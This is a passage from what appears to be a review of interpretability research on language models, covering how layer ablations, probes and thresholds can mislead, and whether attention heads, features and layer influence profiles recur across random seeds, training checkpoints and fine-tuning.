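Of 81 units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, so it works against the right verdict. It contributes 1 at λ = 0 and 4 at λ = −1. In an ablation study, it would look like a backup that switches on when needed, although it follows the same rule throughout.

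On this account, the standard ablation methods apply different doses without the experimenter choosing them. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. For the true statement, setting the neuron to the mean of 2 gives a dose of 0. Resampling from the false statement gives −1, and setting the neuron to zero gives −2, which is past the false statement's value. Zero ablation therefore reverses and exaggerates the signal instead of removing it. Ahmad and colleagues tested one task and small units within layers, so whole layers may not follow the same rule.

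Self-repair also occurs without deletion. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 logits of compensation after ablating ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL, and finds compensation when the model's weights are rounded to lower precision.

A damage curve correctly shows what the model loses without each layer, but because of self-repair it can greatly understate what the layer contributes to the intact model. It also can't predict the effect of removing several layers at once. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision model lowered its score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing them one at a time.

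### Information that a model contains and information that it uses

Probes and the logit lens avoid these problems because they leave the model intact, but they show only what an observer can read from the stream. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested the difference between what can be decoded from the stream and what the model uses. They studied two-layer transformers that predict sequences of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched.

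A probe could partly recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67, yet removing the directions the probe used hardly affected accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket severely reduced accuracy. In the harder versions of the task, it lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by only 1.4 points.

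The model may still use the information the probes found. Sharma and colleagues fitted the probes to the output of the final block. If they also removed the probe directions there, the removal came too late to affect the attention that finds the matching bracket. When they removed probe directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, attention to the matching bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89.

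In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) raises a more general objection to such tests. Suppose that the stream stores the same fact y in two coordinates, as (y, y), and that the probe reads the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read the fact. The model's performance then collapses if it uses the first coordinate and stays the same if it uses the second, although the information remains in both cases. In small sequence models, newly fitted probes recovered almost all of the original accuracy after such an ablation in 58 of 60 runs.

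The number of directions an experiment removes can reverse its conclusion. In Pythia-160M, fine-tuned to track whether a binary string contains an odd or even number of ones, removing one probe direction never lowered accuracy by more than 3.6 percentage points on average. When Jiang kept fitting new probes and removing their directions, up to a total of 256, the model lost 71 per cent of its above-chance accuracy. Removing 256 random directions reduced that accuracy by 2.4 per cent.

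Jiang also found that information is easiest to read at one depth, while removing a probe direction does the most harm at another. On a bracket-counting task, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, its last layer (counting from 0). Removing, or ablating, the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, where performance fell by 30 points on average, compared with 0.4 for a random direction. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, probe accuracy peaked at layer 22 and ablation damage at layer 9. The ablation peaks are uncertain, because the drops there varied widely across four fine-tuning seeds, with standard deviations of 19 and 23 points. Still, a probe curve and an ablation curve can peak at different depths without contradicting each other.

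### Peaks, thresholds and averages

Comparing models by their peak layers can make nearly identical models look different. Suppose two runs have identical true profiles in which ten middle layers tie for the largest effect, and measurement noise decides which of the ten comes out highest. The two runs would then have the same peak layer only one time in ten, and their peaks would be 3.3 layers apart on average.

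Jiang gives a real example from a four-layer Mamba model. On the bracket task, its probes were perfect at more than one layer, so a tie-break chose the "best" layer, which was layer 2 for some seeds and layer 3 for others. Removing the probe's direction reduced above-chance accuracy by 12 to 14 per cent at layer 2 but not at layer 3. Averaging over seeds made it look as if the models differed, when the tie-break had selected different layers. This example concerns the best probe layer in a model that isn't a transformer, but any curve with a flat top has the same problem, and many influence profiles are flat in the middle.

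A threshold can also determine the shape of a profile. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, counted "causally active" features at eight depths in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the residual stream in terms of a large dictionary of features, and estimated how much each feature affects the output. They set the threshold separately for each layer so that the top 2 per cent of 16,384 features would pass. As they acknowledge, this is why the count was 328 at every depth.

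They did measure the score that a feature needed to reach the top 2 per cent, which fell by a factor of 20 between layers 1 and 23. A threshold suited to layer 1 would therefore admit fewer than 328 features at layer 23, and one suited to layer 23 would admit more than 328 at layer 1. This contradicts their conclusion, in one caption, that a single absolute threshold would over-count active features in late layers. For the same model, the profile is flat with a relative threshold and should fall with an absolute one.

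Averages and maxima can conflict just as much. Suppose that skipping layer A changes the prediction by 0.1 at each of 1,000 tokens, while skipping layer B changes it by 0.01 at 999 tokens and by 0.9 at one. Layer A then has about nine times layer B's average effect but only a ninth of its maximum effect. Lad and colleagues' averages and Csordás and colleagues' maxima could therefore rank the same model's layers differently. Testing more tokens can also raise a maximum but never lower it, so comparing maxima from samples of different sizes is risky.

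The measured damage also depends on the test. If skipping a layer causes an error at 1 per cent of tokens, a test that scores each token after correct preceding text will show little damage. But if the model has to write a 200-token solution and any error ruins it, only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent, of its solutions will avoid an error. This could partly explain why earlier studies found mathematics unusually sensitive to layer removal. Two scores for the same prediction can also disagree. Across the blocks of the smallest MambaVision model, the gap between real and shuffled damage measured by accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the same gap measured by the log-probability of the right class.

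### Agreement between methods

Different methods have different flaws, so a pattern that appears under several of them is unlikely to come from a flaw in only one. The sensitivity of early layers meets this standard fairly well. Lad and colleagues found this sensitivity when they deleted layers, and McGrath and colleagues found large total effects in early layers with resample ablation, so it doesn't appear only when what a layer writes is replaced with zeros.

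The division between the halves of Llama 3.1 70B also appears when no layer is skipped. The size and direction of the layers' writes still change near the middle, so skipping cannot have caused that change. Kim and Lim's measure of dependence between layers rose during training while the method stayed the same, so the method alone cannot have produced the rise.

Agreement between ablation methods is weaker evidence when the methods share a flaw. In MambaVision, mean and resample ablation ranked the 12 blocks almost identically (correlation 0.96), but the shuffled changes also gave a ranking similar to mean ablation's (correlation 0.83). All three disturb the stream at the same places, so they should agree if some places are more fragile than others.

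Sometimes part of the agreement is guaranteed. Sharma and colleagues confirmed their attention result with activation patching, which recovered nothing before the second layer's attention and everything after it. They note that full recovery was inevitable, because once the stream at the closing bracket is back to normal, the remaining computation must produce the normal output. Only the lack of recovery before that point is independent evidence.

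Different interventions can also give different results. Sarkar and Deka's feature scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the results of activation patching, 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation, and the last was not clearly different from zero. The measurement is therefore a poor explanation for the division between the halves in Llama, but it could plausibly explain the flat middle of a damage curve and small differences between peak layers.

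### Checks for comparing profiles

A sound comparison between models or training runs needs several safeguards:

- Plot the full curve for every run. If one layer has to stand for the curve, report all the layers whose values are within measurement error of the maximum. Averaging the runs first can also mislead, because sharp peaks at different depths average out to a broad plateau.
- Compare each ablation with random changes of the same size at the same place, and use several random draws. With a single draw, Kousar and Zia estimated that content accounted for 1.65 points of the damage at the first block of Swin-T, another vision transformer. With ten draws, the estimate fell to 0.32.
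- Use more than one replacement for the missing write and more than one score, along with some measurement that leaves the model intact. After removing a probe's direction, fit a new probe to check that the information has gone.
- Show any count of important layers or features under both an absolute and a relative threshold.
- Estimate the variation between training seeds separately from the variation between prompts. Kousar and Zia tested 50,000 images, which made their error bars narrow, but only one trained checkpoint of each MambaVision size was available. More images would narrow the error bars further without showing how much the profile would change if someone trained the model again.

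## Does the pattern recur across random seeds?

Nearly every influence profile described so far comes from a single training run of each model. Repeating a run with a new seed takes as much compute as the first run, so researchers have done it many times only with small models. Across these repeated runs, the kinds of attention head that appear at each depth are fairly consistent, and the points in training when some of them appear are very consistent. The individual heads are much less consistent. Apparently no one has tested whether the damage from skipping each layer is also consistent across seeds.

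*PolyPythias* (2025) is a large public collection of repeated training runs. It adds nine new seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making 50 runs with the original models. The project found that performance on standard tasks, internal representations and how the weights changed during training were largely stable across runs, with some exceptions.

Papers disagree on whether a new seed changes the data order in these runs. Rivière and Trott (2025) write in *Start Making Sense(s)* that every run saw the same sequence of text, while *PolyPythias* describes runs with different data orders. If the order does change, differences between runs could come from either the data order or the initial weights. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, also offers versions of Pythia-160M that differ from the original only in their initial weights, which researchers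 could use to separate the two effects.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Two runs can agree in some respects and not in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a component of one model might correspond to a component of another:

| Kind of correspondence | What the two components have in common |
|---|---|
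| Functional | They do the same job, wherever they are |
| Positional | They are at the same depth, absolute or relative |
| Developmental | They emerge at a similar point in training |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Layers can be matched between runs by position, but heads within a layer can't be matched by number. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, while swapping two layers changes it. So if the third head of layer 5 has some role in one run, it makes sense to check whether any head in layer 5 has that role in another run, but not whether the third head does.

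An influence profile gives the size of the effect at each depth, so it describes both function and position. Most studies comparing random seeds have measured something else, usually which tokens attention heads attend to.

### Matching attention heads between runs

Bali and colleagues asked whether training the same architecture twice on the same data would produce the same attention heads. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-style models. Of these, 24 cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, blocks with or without MLPs, and the Adam or AdamW optimiser. They trained each of these 50 times, using 2 billion tokens of text per run. The other two configurations, one for each optimiser, are the largest in the study. Both are 12-layer models of the GPT-2 small design with 124 million parameters, trained 5 times each on 9 billion tokens from a different dataset.

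To compare heads, they used attention patterns. A head's pattern on a prompt is a grid of numbers with one row for each token, showing how that token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it. The rows and columns refer to the prompt, so patterns from separate runs are directly comparable even though the runs' internal vectors are not. Bali and colleagues chose one run of each configuration as the anchor and scored each of its heads in three steps:

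```
similarity(i, j) = cosine between the patterns of anchor head i and head j
                   in another run, averaged over 100 prompts
match(i, run)    = highest similarity(i, j) over all heads j in the same layer of that run
stability(i)     = average of match(i, run) over all the other runs
```

Suppose that a head in the anchor has similarities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 to the four heads in the same layer of a second run, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 to those of a third. Its best matches are 0.9 and 0.7, so its stability is their average, 0.8. Taking the best match avoids relying on head numbers, which are arbitrary. A layer's stability is the average over its heads.

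In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the output. The same dip appeared in the other deep configurations. In all the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.8. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened as models got deeper.

Individual heads in the middle layers thus vary from run to run, but the region where they vary most is much the same in every deep configuration. This suggests that a model's organisation by depth can be stable even when its heads are not. The evidence is a little weaker than 50 runs per configuration might imply, because each curve measures how well the heads of one anchor run match those of the other runs. The finding that the location recurs therefore rests on ten anchor runs, one for each 8- or 12-layer configuration.

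Bali and colleagues then let each head match a head in any layer of the other run. Most of the best matches were still at the same depth, though matches in the middle layers spread further into neighbouring layers. They also mapped heads from all the configurations, placing heads close together if their outputs varied across prompts in similar ways. Heads clustered by relative depth, and Bali and colleagues infer that a head's role depends more on its relative position than on details such as the total number of layers.

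The optimiser changed how much the runs differed, but not which layers differed most. AdamW made heads more stable in the deeper models and in all the models without MLPs, and it narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers. Perplexity barely changed. Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help to determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all ten deeper configurations, though it ranged from −0.84 to −0.03.

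### What the matching score leaves out

Part of the dip in the middle layers may reflect the variety of heads within a layer rather than differences between runs. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers tend to resemble the other heads in their own layer, while middle heads are more distinct. If all eight heads in a layer always attended to the first token in every run, each would perfectly match any head in the same layer of another run, and the layer would score 1.0 even though none of its heads had a role of its own. Having more heads to compare also raises the best match score, which may be why the gap between layers was slightly smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8.

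Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which Bali and colleagues attribute to more variable interactions between tokens. Some of the fall follows from the measure itself. For example, if one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token, their attention patterns match only in the first two rows, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second token's predecessor is the first token. On a prompt of n tokens, the cosine similarity of the two patterns is 2/n, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50. A score of 0.70 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, but the layers can still be compared with each other because they all received the same prompts.

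More importantly, an attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what it copies or how much it writes. Two heads with identical patterns would get a perfect similarity score even if one wrote ten times as much as the other and had a far greater effect on the output.

A low score can be just as misleading about the layer as a whole. Suppose one head produces most of a layer's output in one run, while two heads with different attention patterns produce it together in another. The heads would match poorly, but if their outputs added up to the same total, skipping the layer would do the same damage in both runs.

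The comparison of residual streams fits this possibility. Bali and colleagues measured similarity with CKA, the score that Usama and Chang applied to separate language models, and found that the stream was consistently more stable across runs than the heads that write to it. They suggest that the training objective and the shared stream lead runs to similar representations even though their heads differ. This is plausible, but CKA and the matching score use different scales, so a higher number on one does not by itself mean closer agreement. Untrained models can also have high CKA, so without an untrained baseline it is unclear how much of the stream's stability comes from training.

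Bali and colleagues tested causal influence only within the anchor runs. They switched off one head at a time, measured the rise in perplexity, and, within each layer, correlated this rise with the head's stability. The correlations were small and noisy, though unstable heads tended to matter more in deeper layers. With only eight heads per layer, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so this trend deserves little weight. The test also cannot show whether a head or a layer would have the same effect in another run.

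### When heads appear, and in which layer

Timing varies least across seeds. Trott studied "1-back" heads, which direct attention from each token to the previous one, in nine seeds each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token in a set of English stories, and tracked the highest-scoring head in each run. Strong 1-back attention emerged around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes.

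A single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95 per cent of the variation in the highest score. Any set of runs with a jump at about the same time would fit a common curve well, though, because 12 of the 16 checkpoints come no later than step 1,000, so much of the data covers the period before these heads have fully formed. The jump does seem to recur, somewhere between steps 512 and 2,000.

The layer containing the strongest 1-back head varied considerably more between seeds, and especially between sizes. The position results also depended on the exact definition of 1-back attention, but the timing results did not. Trott warns that an attention pattern alone does not establish what a head does.

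Rivière and Trott found the same contrast with a more specific task, distinguishing the meanings of an ambiguous noun. For example, "lamb" suggests food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that direct attention from the noun to the word that determines its meaning. They also measured how well the model separated the meanings by checking how closely the distances between its vectors for the noun predicted people's judgments of how related two uses were.

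In the main release of Pythia-14M, which has six layers of four heads each, the strongest such head was in layer 3. Disabling the attention of this head and another in the same layer, separately or together, lowered the model's score more than disabling two control heads did. The difference was about 21 per cent of the original score. These heads therefore had a causal role in at least one run, though the model was poor at the task to begin with.

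Rivière and Trott then followed nine other seeds of Pythia-14M through all 154 checkpoints. In each run, the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. The performance curves still had a similar shape. Evidently, models with the same architecture can develop the same ability at about the same time but in different layers.

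The two layers are adjacent, but because the model has only six layers, their relative depths differ noticeably, at 0.50 and 0.67. Choosing the single strongest head may exaggerate the difference. If the best heads in layers 3 and 4 had almost the same score, a small change could change which one ranks first, much as ties changed the "best" probe layer between seeds in Jiang's Mamba model. Rivière and Trott report no ablations for the other seeds, so it is unknown whether the layer 4 heads affect the output as much as the layer 3 heads do.

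The two studies of timing may be tracking some of the same heads. In Rivière and Trott's original sentences, the disambiguating word comes right before the noun, so an ordinary 1-back head would attend to it. When they inserted "sort of" to make "friendly sort of lamb", the strongest head in the main model attended mostly to the word just before "lamb" instead of to "friendly". Another head in the layer still attended to the disambiguating word. The timing could also match because the models share a training recipe.

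### The same roles in different heads

In two-layer models, researchers can compare the roles of heads one by one. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four runs of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The runs differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data.

One role they examined is induction, which means continuing a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. If "the cat" has appeared once, an induction head raises the probability of "cat" after the next "the". It does this with the help of a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came before. Previous-token and induction heads, along with a head that attends to the current token, were present in all four runs:

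| Run | Previous-token heads in layer 1 | Current-token head in layer 1 | Induction heads in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

The head numbers (0 to 7) are arbitrary, so it doesn't matter that they differ between runs. The number of heads in each role is more informative. Runs 1 and 4 use two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other runs use one of each. Removing a single induction head might do more harm in a run that has only one.

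Each role also appears in the same layer in all four runs, but for induction the two-layer architecture allows no other arrangement. An induction head has to read the output of a previous-token head, so the previous-token head must be in the first layer and the induction head in the second. A deeper model would need the same order, but the previous-token head could be in any layer before the induction head. The architecture therefore limits where these roles can appear without determining the exact layer.

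Wang and colleagues also measured susceptibility, which comes closer to capturing a head's influence than attention patterns do. A head's susceptibility for a token measures whether small random changes to the head's weights that make the model worse overall also tend to make it worse, or better, at predicting that token. The model has 16 heads, so each token gets 16 susceptibilities. At several points in training, Wang and colleagues plotted the tokens so that those with similar susceptibilities were close together.

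The maps were very similar in all four runs. The same types of token, such as word endings, numbers and repeated sequences, ended up in the same areas. All four runs also ended with a cluster of spaces that follow other spaces, but this cluster separated from the other tokens partway through training in only two of them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the overall organisation results partly from the architecture and the data distribution, while the choice of heads is contingent. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of architecture and data, because both were the same in every run. The maps may also be similar partly because of a very simple pattern. In the run they studied most closely, 95 per cent of the variation in susceptibility lay along one direction in which all 16 heads rise and fall together. Runs could share that pattern even if their heads divided the work differently.

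### Features in rotated coordinates

Two runs may use different coordinates for the residual stream, so any comparison of their vectors has to account for this first. Suppose one run encodes the number of open brackets along the first axis and another encodes it along a diagonal. Each run's later layers can learn to read from the appropriate direction, so the two models could give identical outputs even though their vectors looked unrelated.

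McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that separate training runs differ mainly in this way. The study compared nine seeds of Pythia-70M by training a sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature dictionary that Sarkar and Deka used, on one run and applying it to the others. It measured the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average vector. The average between runs ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the location in the model, and was negative in most of the later layers.

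McCann then ran the same text through two models and found the rotation R that brought their streams closest together:

```
R = the rotation that minimises ‖A(n) × R − A(1)‖
```

Here A(1) and A(n) contain the activations of the two runs. After this rotation, the old autoencoder reconstructed the new run's stream with an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99. The rotations were as large as random rotations, so the axes of one run had no special relation to the axes of another.

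Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are the same. In a much smaller model, McCann gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and the same correlations between coordinates as the real activations, and it reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Much of the high score after rotation could therefore come from the overall shape of the data, even if the runs share few individual features.

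Comparing the activity of single features is a stricter test. For each autoencoder feature, McCann measured the correlation between its activity in two Pythia runs on the same text. The average correlation was below 0.08 everywhere before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Even after rotation, many features respond to different tokens in different runs.

A rotation does not change an influence profile. Skipping a layer replaces its write with zero, which remains zero after rotation. The relative change that Csordás and colleagues measured depends only on the lengths of vectors, which rotation also leaves unchanged. If two runs differed only by a rotation, their influence profiles would be identical, even though their raw vectors would show no resemblance.

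McCann also compared ablation effects across seeds, but only in the smaller model, a two-layer transformer that processes bracket sequences and has 104,000 parameters and ten components to ablate. McCann trained five runs and matched the components of the other four to those of the first. The effects of removing each component in the first run correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in the other four, even though the models' outputs were almost the same.

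These five runs should have been unusually alike, because they shared the same fixed input and output weights. An imperfect match between components could have lowered the correlations, and with only ten components each correlation is imprecise. Still, the result shows that models can behave alike while depending on matched components to different degrees. It provides little evidence about whole layers, because the ten components come from only two layers.

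McCann also tested whether a direction in the stream has the same effect in different runs. A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of text, and adding it to the stream changes the model's output. McCann built three such vectors from the first run of the small model and added them to the other four. The vector for bracket depth had about the same effect as in its own run. Another had to be about four times as strong to have the same effect, and the third disrupted the other runs far more than its own. In Pythia-70M, all three vectors McCann tried changed other runs' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the run they came from. McCann didn't first rotate the vectors to match the other runs' coordinates, which could explain much of the difference.

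### What this means for influence profiles

The studies give different answers for layers, heads, features and time of emergence, and hardly any of them compared causal effects between runs:

| Level | Agreement between seeds | Evidence on causal influence across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Heads mostly match others at a similar depth, and the least stable region recurs in deep configurations | No layer-skipping comparison |
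| Head | Weakest in the middle layers; the number of heads in a role can vary | Moderate agreement in one very small model |
| Feature | Partial, and only after a rotation | Unrotated steering vectors mostly have different effects in other runs |
| Time of emergence | Close for the attention heads studied so far | None |

The influence profile across layers is unlikely to be completely accidental, since runs that place similar heads at similar depths probably have somewhat similar profiles. But this is inferred from attention patterns and ignores the MLPs, which contribute the rest of what each layer adds to the residual stream. Shifts of a layer or two, like the one between layers 3 and 4 in Pythia-14M, are also still possible.

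The instability of the middle heads may be related to the robust middle of the damage curve. If a model loses little when one of its middle heads is removed, many arrangements of those heads could predict text about equally well, and the seed could determine which one a run reaches. McCann's small model is a limited example. Two of its heads wrote about as much as the useful ones but could be removed with almost no effect, and McCann reports that the weights of such heads diverge between runs because training doesn't push them towards the same values. However, Bali and colleagues' noisy ablation results suggest that in deeper layers the unstable heads are, if anything, more important than the stable ones.

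No published study appears to compare full layer-skipping profiles across seeds in models with more than a billion parameters, and none of the seed studies discussed here does so in smaller models. The comparison is possible at smaller sizes, since *PolyPythias* includes nine additional runs of the 24-layer Pythia-410M. A researcher could skip each layer in all ten runs and compare the differences between seeds with those between samples of text. The collection stops at 410 million parameters, far below Llama 3.1 70B, where Csordás and colleagues found a sharp division near the middle. It is unknown whether the division would appear at the same layer in a second training run of that model.

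## Does the pattern persist across checkpoints and fine-tuning?

A layer's role could also change within a single training run, long after it first forms. In Pythia, many attention heads take on recognisable roles within the first few billion tokens, but training continues for nearly 300 billion more. Developers then usually fine-tune the finished model to follow instructions or reason at length. Models seem to keep their methods for simple tasks longer than they keep the particular heads that carry them out, and the layers most important for mathematics seem to remain so after fine-tuning. Neither finding is strong evidence for an architectural cause, because every checkpoint and fine-tuned version inherits its weights from the same run.

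### Lasting methods and changing heads

Tigges and colleagues tracked four simple tasks across Pythia's training on 300 billion tokens. One was finishing the sentence about John and Mary. The others were choosing a pronoun that matched a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. At each checkpoint, they looked for a small circuit of attention heads and MLPs that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when they corrupted everything outside it.

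Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. The heads that copy the right name into the answer emerged between 2 and 8 billion, around when performance rose. Performance then stayed fairly steady, but the heads kept changing. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 (counting from 0) began copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, in layer 5, predicted the next item in a series such as the days of the week. It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11, the last layer, became better at it.

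To see whether the method had changed too, they divided the John and Mary task into three steps. Some heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others pass this information on, and a third group copies the name that occurred once or suppresses the repeated one. For each step they calculated

```
share = effect of ablating the heads assigned to the step
        / effect of ablating all the heads that could supply it
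```

The shares generally stayed above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads in the final step, with no dramatic shifts when individual heads changed roles. However, Tigges and colleagues selected the heads afresh at each checkpoint, so their result shows that some heads always carried out each step, but not that those heads stayed in the same layers. A role can pass between two heads in one layer without changing the influence profile, but if it moves from layer 5 to layer 11, the profile should change on any task that needs that role.

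Newer work adds random seeds and individual neurons. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. Their measure is the agreement gap G, the average log ratio between the probabilities of two verb forms, such as "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinet". They tested a set of neurons in two ways:

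```
necessity   = (G normal − G with the neurons set to their average) / G normal
sufficiency = (G normal − G with the neurons' values from "The keys ...")
              / (G normal − G on "The keys ...")
```

Suppose the gap is 3.4 for "The key" and −3.4 for "The keys". If averaging the neurons halves the first gap to 1.7, their necessity is 50 per cent. If giving them their values from the plural sentence reduces the first gap to 0, their sufficiency is also 50 per cent.

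By step 2,000, under 2 per cent of the way through training, the ten Pythia-410M runs had a median accuracy of 96.9 per cent. Their circuits then tended to shrink until about halfway through training, although in two cases they grew substantially. Many of the same neurons remained important. In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues needed 21 neurons at step 18,000 to reach 50 per cent on both measures, and 18 of these were still in the circuit at the end. But the heads that carried information from the subject to the verb changed. Two heads controlled agreement early in training, and a third controlled it later.

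*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports similar turnover outside Pythia. Xu screened every head at ten points in the training of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. Only 29% to 33% of the heads in either the early or the final induction circuit were in both. Some early induction heads became attention sinks, and removing them no longer mattered for induction. Others began attending to earlier copies of the current token. Removing these still did damage, because finding an earlier copy is one step of induction. A head can therefore lose its characteristic attention pattern and keep its causal role.

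A pattern that persists across checkpoints isn't necessarily caused by the architecture. In the same study, the first two layers of all three models had no attention sinks at any checkpoint, and Xu calls this an architectural property rather than a learned outcome. But no layer of Pythia-1B had sinks at the start of training, so their continued absence from the first two means only that training never produced them there. Training never produced them in the next two layers of Pythia-1B either, although in OLMo-1B, 11 of the 16 heads in the third layer had become sinks by 264 billion tokens. The architecture may still be why the first two layers never acquire sinks, but showing this would require changing the architecture.

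Turnover may not happen in every model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction heads in a 14-million-parameter model kept their role throughout training. In OLMo-2-1B, however, changes continued until very late in training. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), reuse of the same components within a task peaked in the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, then declined. A final phase on curated text, with a falling learning rate, raised reuse for one task and lowered it for another.

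### How much of a layer's output the model needs

Circuits for single tasks say little about a layer's influence on ordinary text. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, an August 2026 study, comes closer to measuring this. It covers seven models, with eight checkpoints of each and the MLP outputs of six layers. The researchers rewrote each MLP output as a sum of fixed directions and gave every direction a gate z between 0 and 1:

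```
masked output = b + Σ z(i) × u(i) × v(i)
loss          = KL(normal prediction, prediction with masked output) + λ × Σ z(i)
```

Here v(i) is a direction, u(i) is how strongly the output points along it, and b is a constant. The second part of the loss penalises open gates, so minimising the loss selects a mask that keeps as little as possible with the least change to the prediction. The researchers then replaced the real output with the masked one on new text and measured the remaining KL divergence. If it is small, the rest of the model can make nearly the same prediction from what the mask kept.

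The masks kept very little. In the median model, the gates added up to 6.6 per cent of their maximum, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. The masked output was almost as far from the real output as a constant average would be. This fits the earlier finding that removing a single layer usually does little harm to the average prediction.

The researchers also fitted masks that reproduced the MLP output itself, or that preserved what a simple trained map could read from it. For all three kinds of mask, they calculated the rank correlation between the remaining KL divergence and the order of the checkpoints, and between the divergence and the order of the layers:

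| Model | Correlation with checkpoint | Correlation with layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (three sizes) | 0.83 to 1.00 | −0.09 to 0.14 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| EuroBERT-210M | −0.79 to −0.62 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The masks changed the prediction more at later checkpoints in Pythia and OLMo, but less in EuroBERT-210M. If all transformers developed in the same way, the correlation between checkpoint and size of change should at least have the same sign in every model. The EuroBERT models are trained to fill in masked words, but so is ModernCamemBERT, whose correlations were positive on both axes, so this objective alone can't explain the reversal. The models also differ in data, tokenizer and architecture, and each comes from one training run, so the cause is unknown.

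Pythia's profile could have varied across layers even though its correlation with layer was near zero. For example, if the masks at six successive layers caused divergences of 5, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 5, the correlation would be exactly zero, but the profile would have the familiar sensitive ends and robust middle. It is also hard to infer changes in a layer's influence from the correlations with checkpoint. The penalty λ was the same at every checkpoint, so a larger divergence could mean that the mask kept less rather than that the layer had become more important.

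### Features that last

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed individual features instead of whole layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven points in training. They matched two features from successive checkpoints if their activity on the same text had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a feature as persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after initialisation.

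The smaller model had 51 persistent features and the larger one had 49. By step 1,000, 73 per cent of the smaller model's persistent features and 59 per cent of the larger model's were already present. About a third were weakly active even at step 0, when the weights were still random, so chance differences between initial weights may influence which features persist. In repeat runs with other seeds, the number of persistent features varied by no more than 12 per cent, but similar numbers don't show that the features were the same.

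To test whether these features matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once from the four layers and measured how much the model's loss rose. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of features from two control groups. Features in the first group were about as general (their activity also covered that of many narrower features) but had not persisted. Features in the second group had no narrower ones beneath them.

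| Features removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M (95% interval) | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| General but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| With no narrower features beneath them | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

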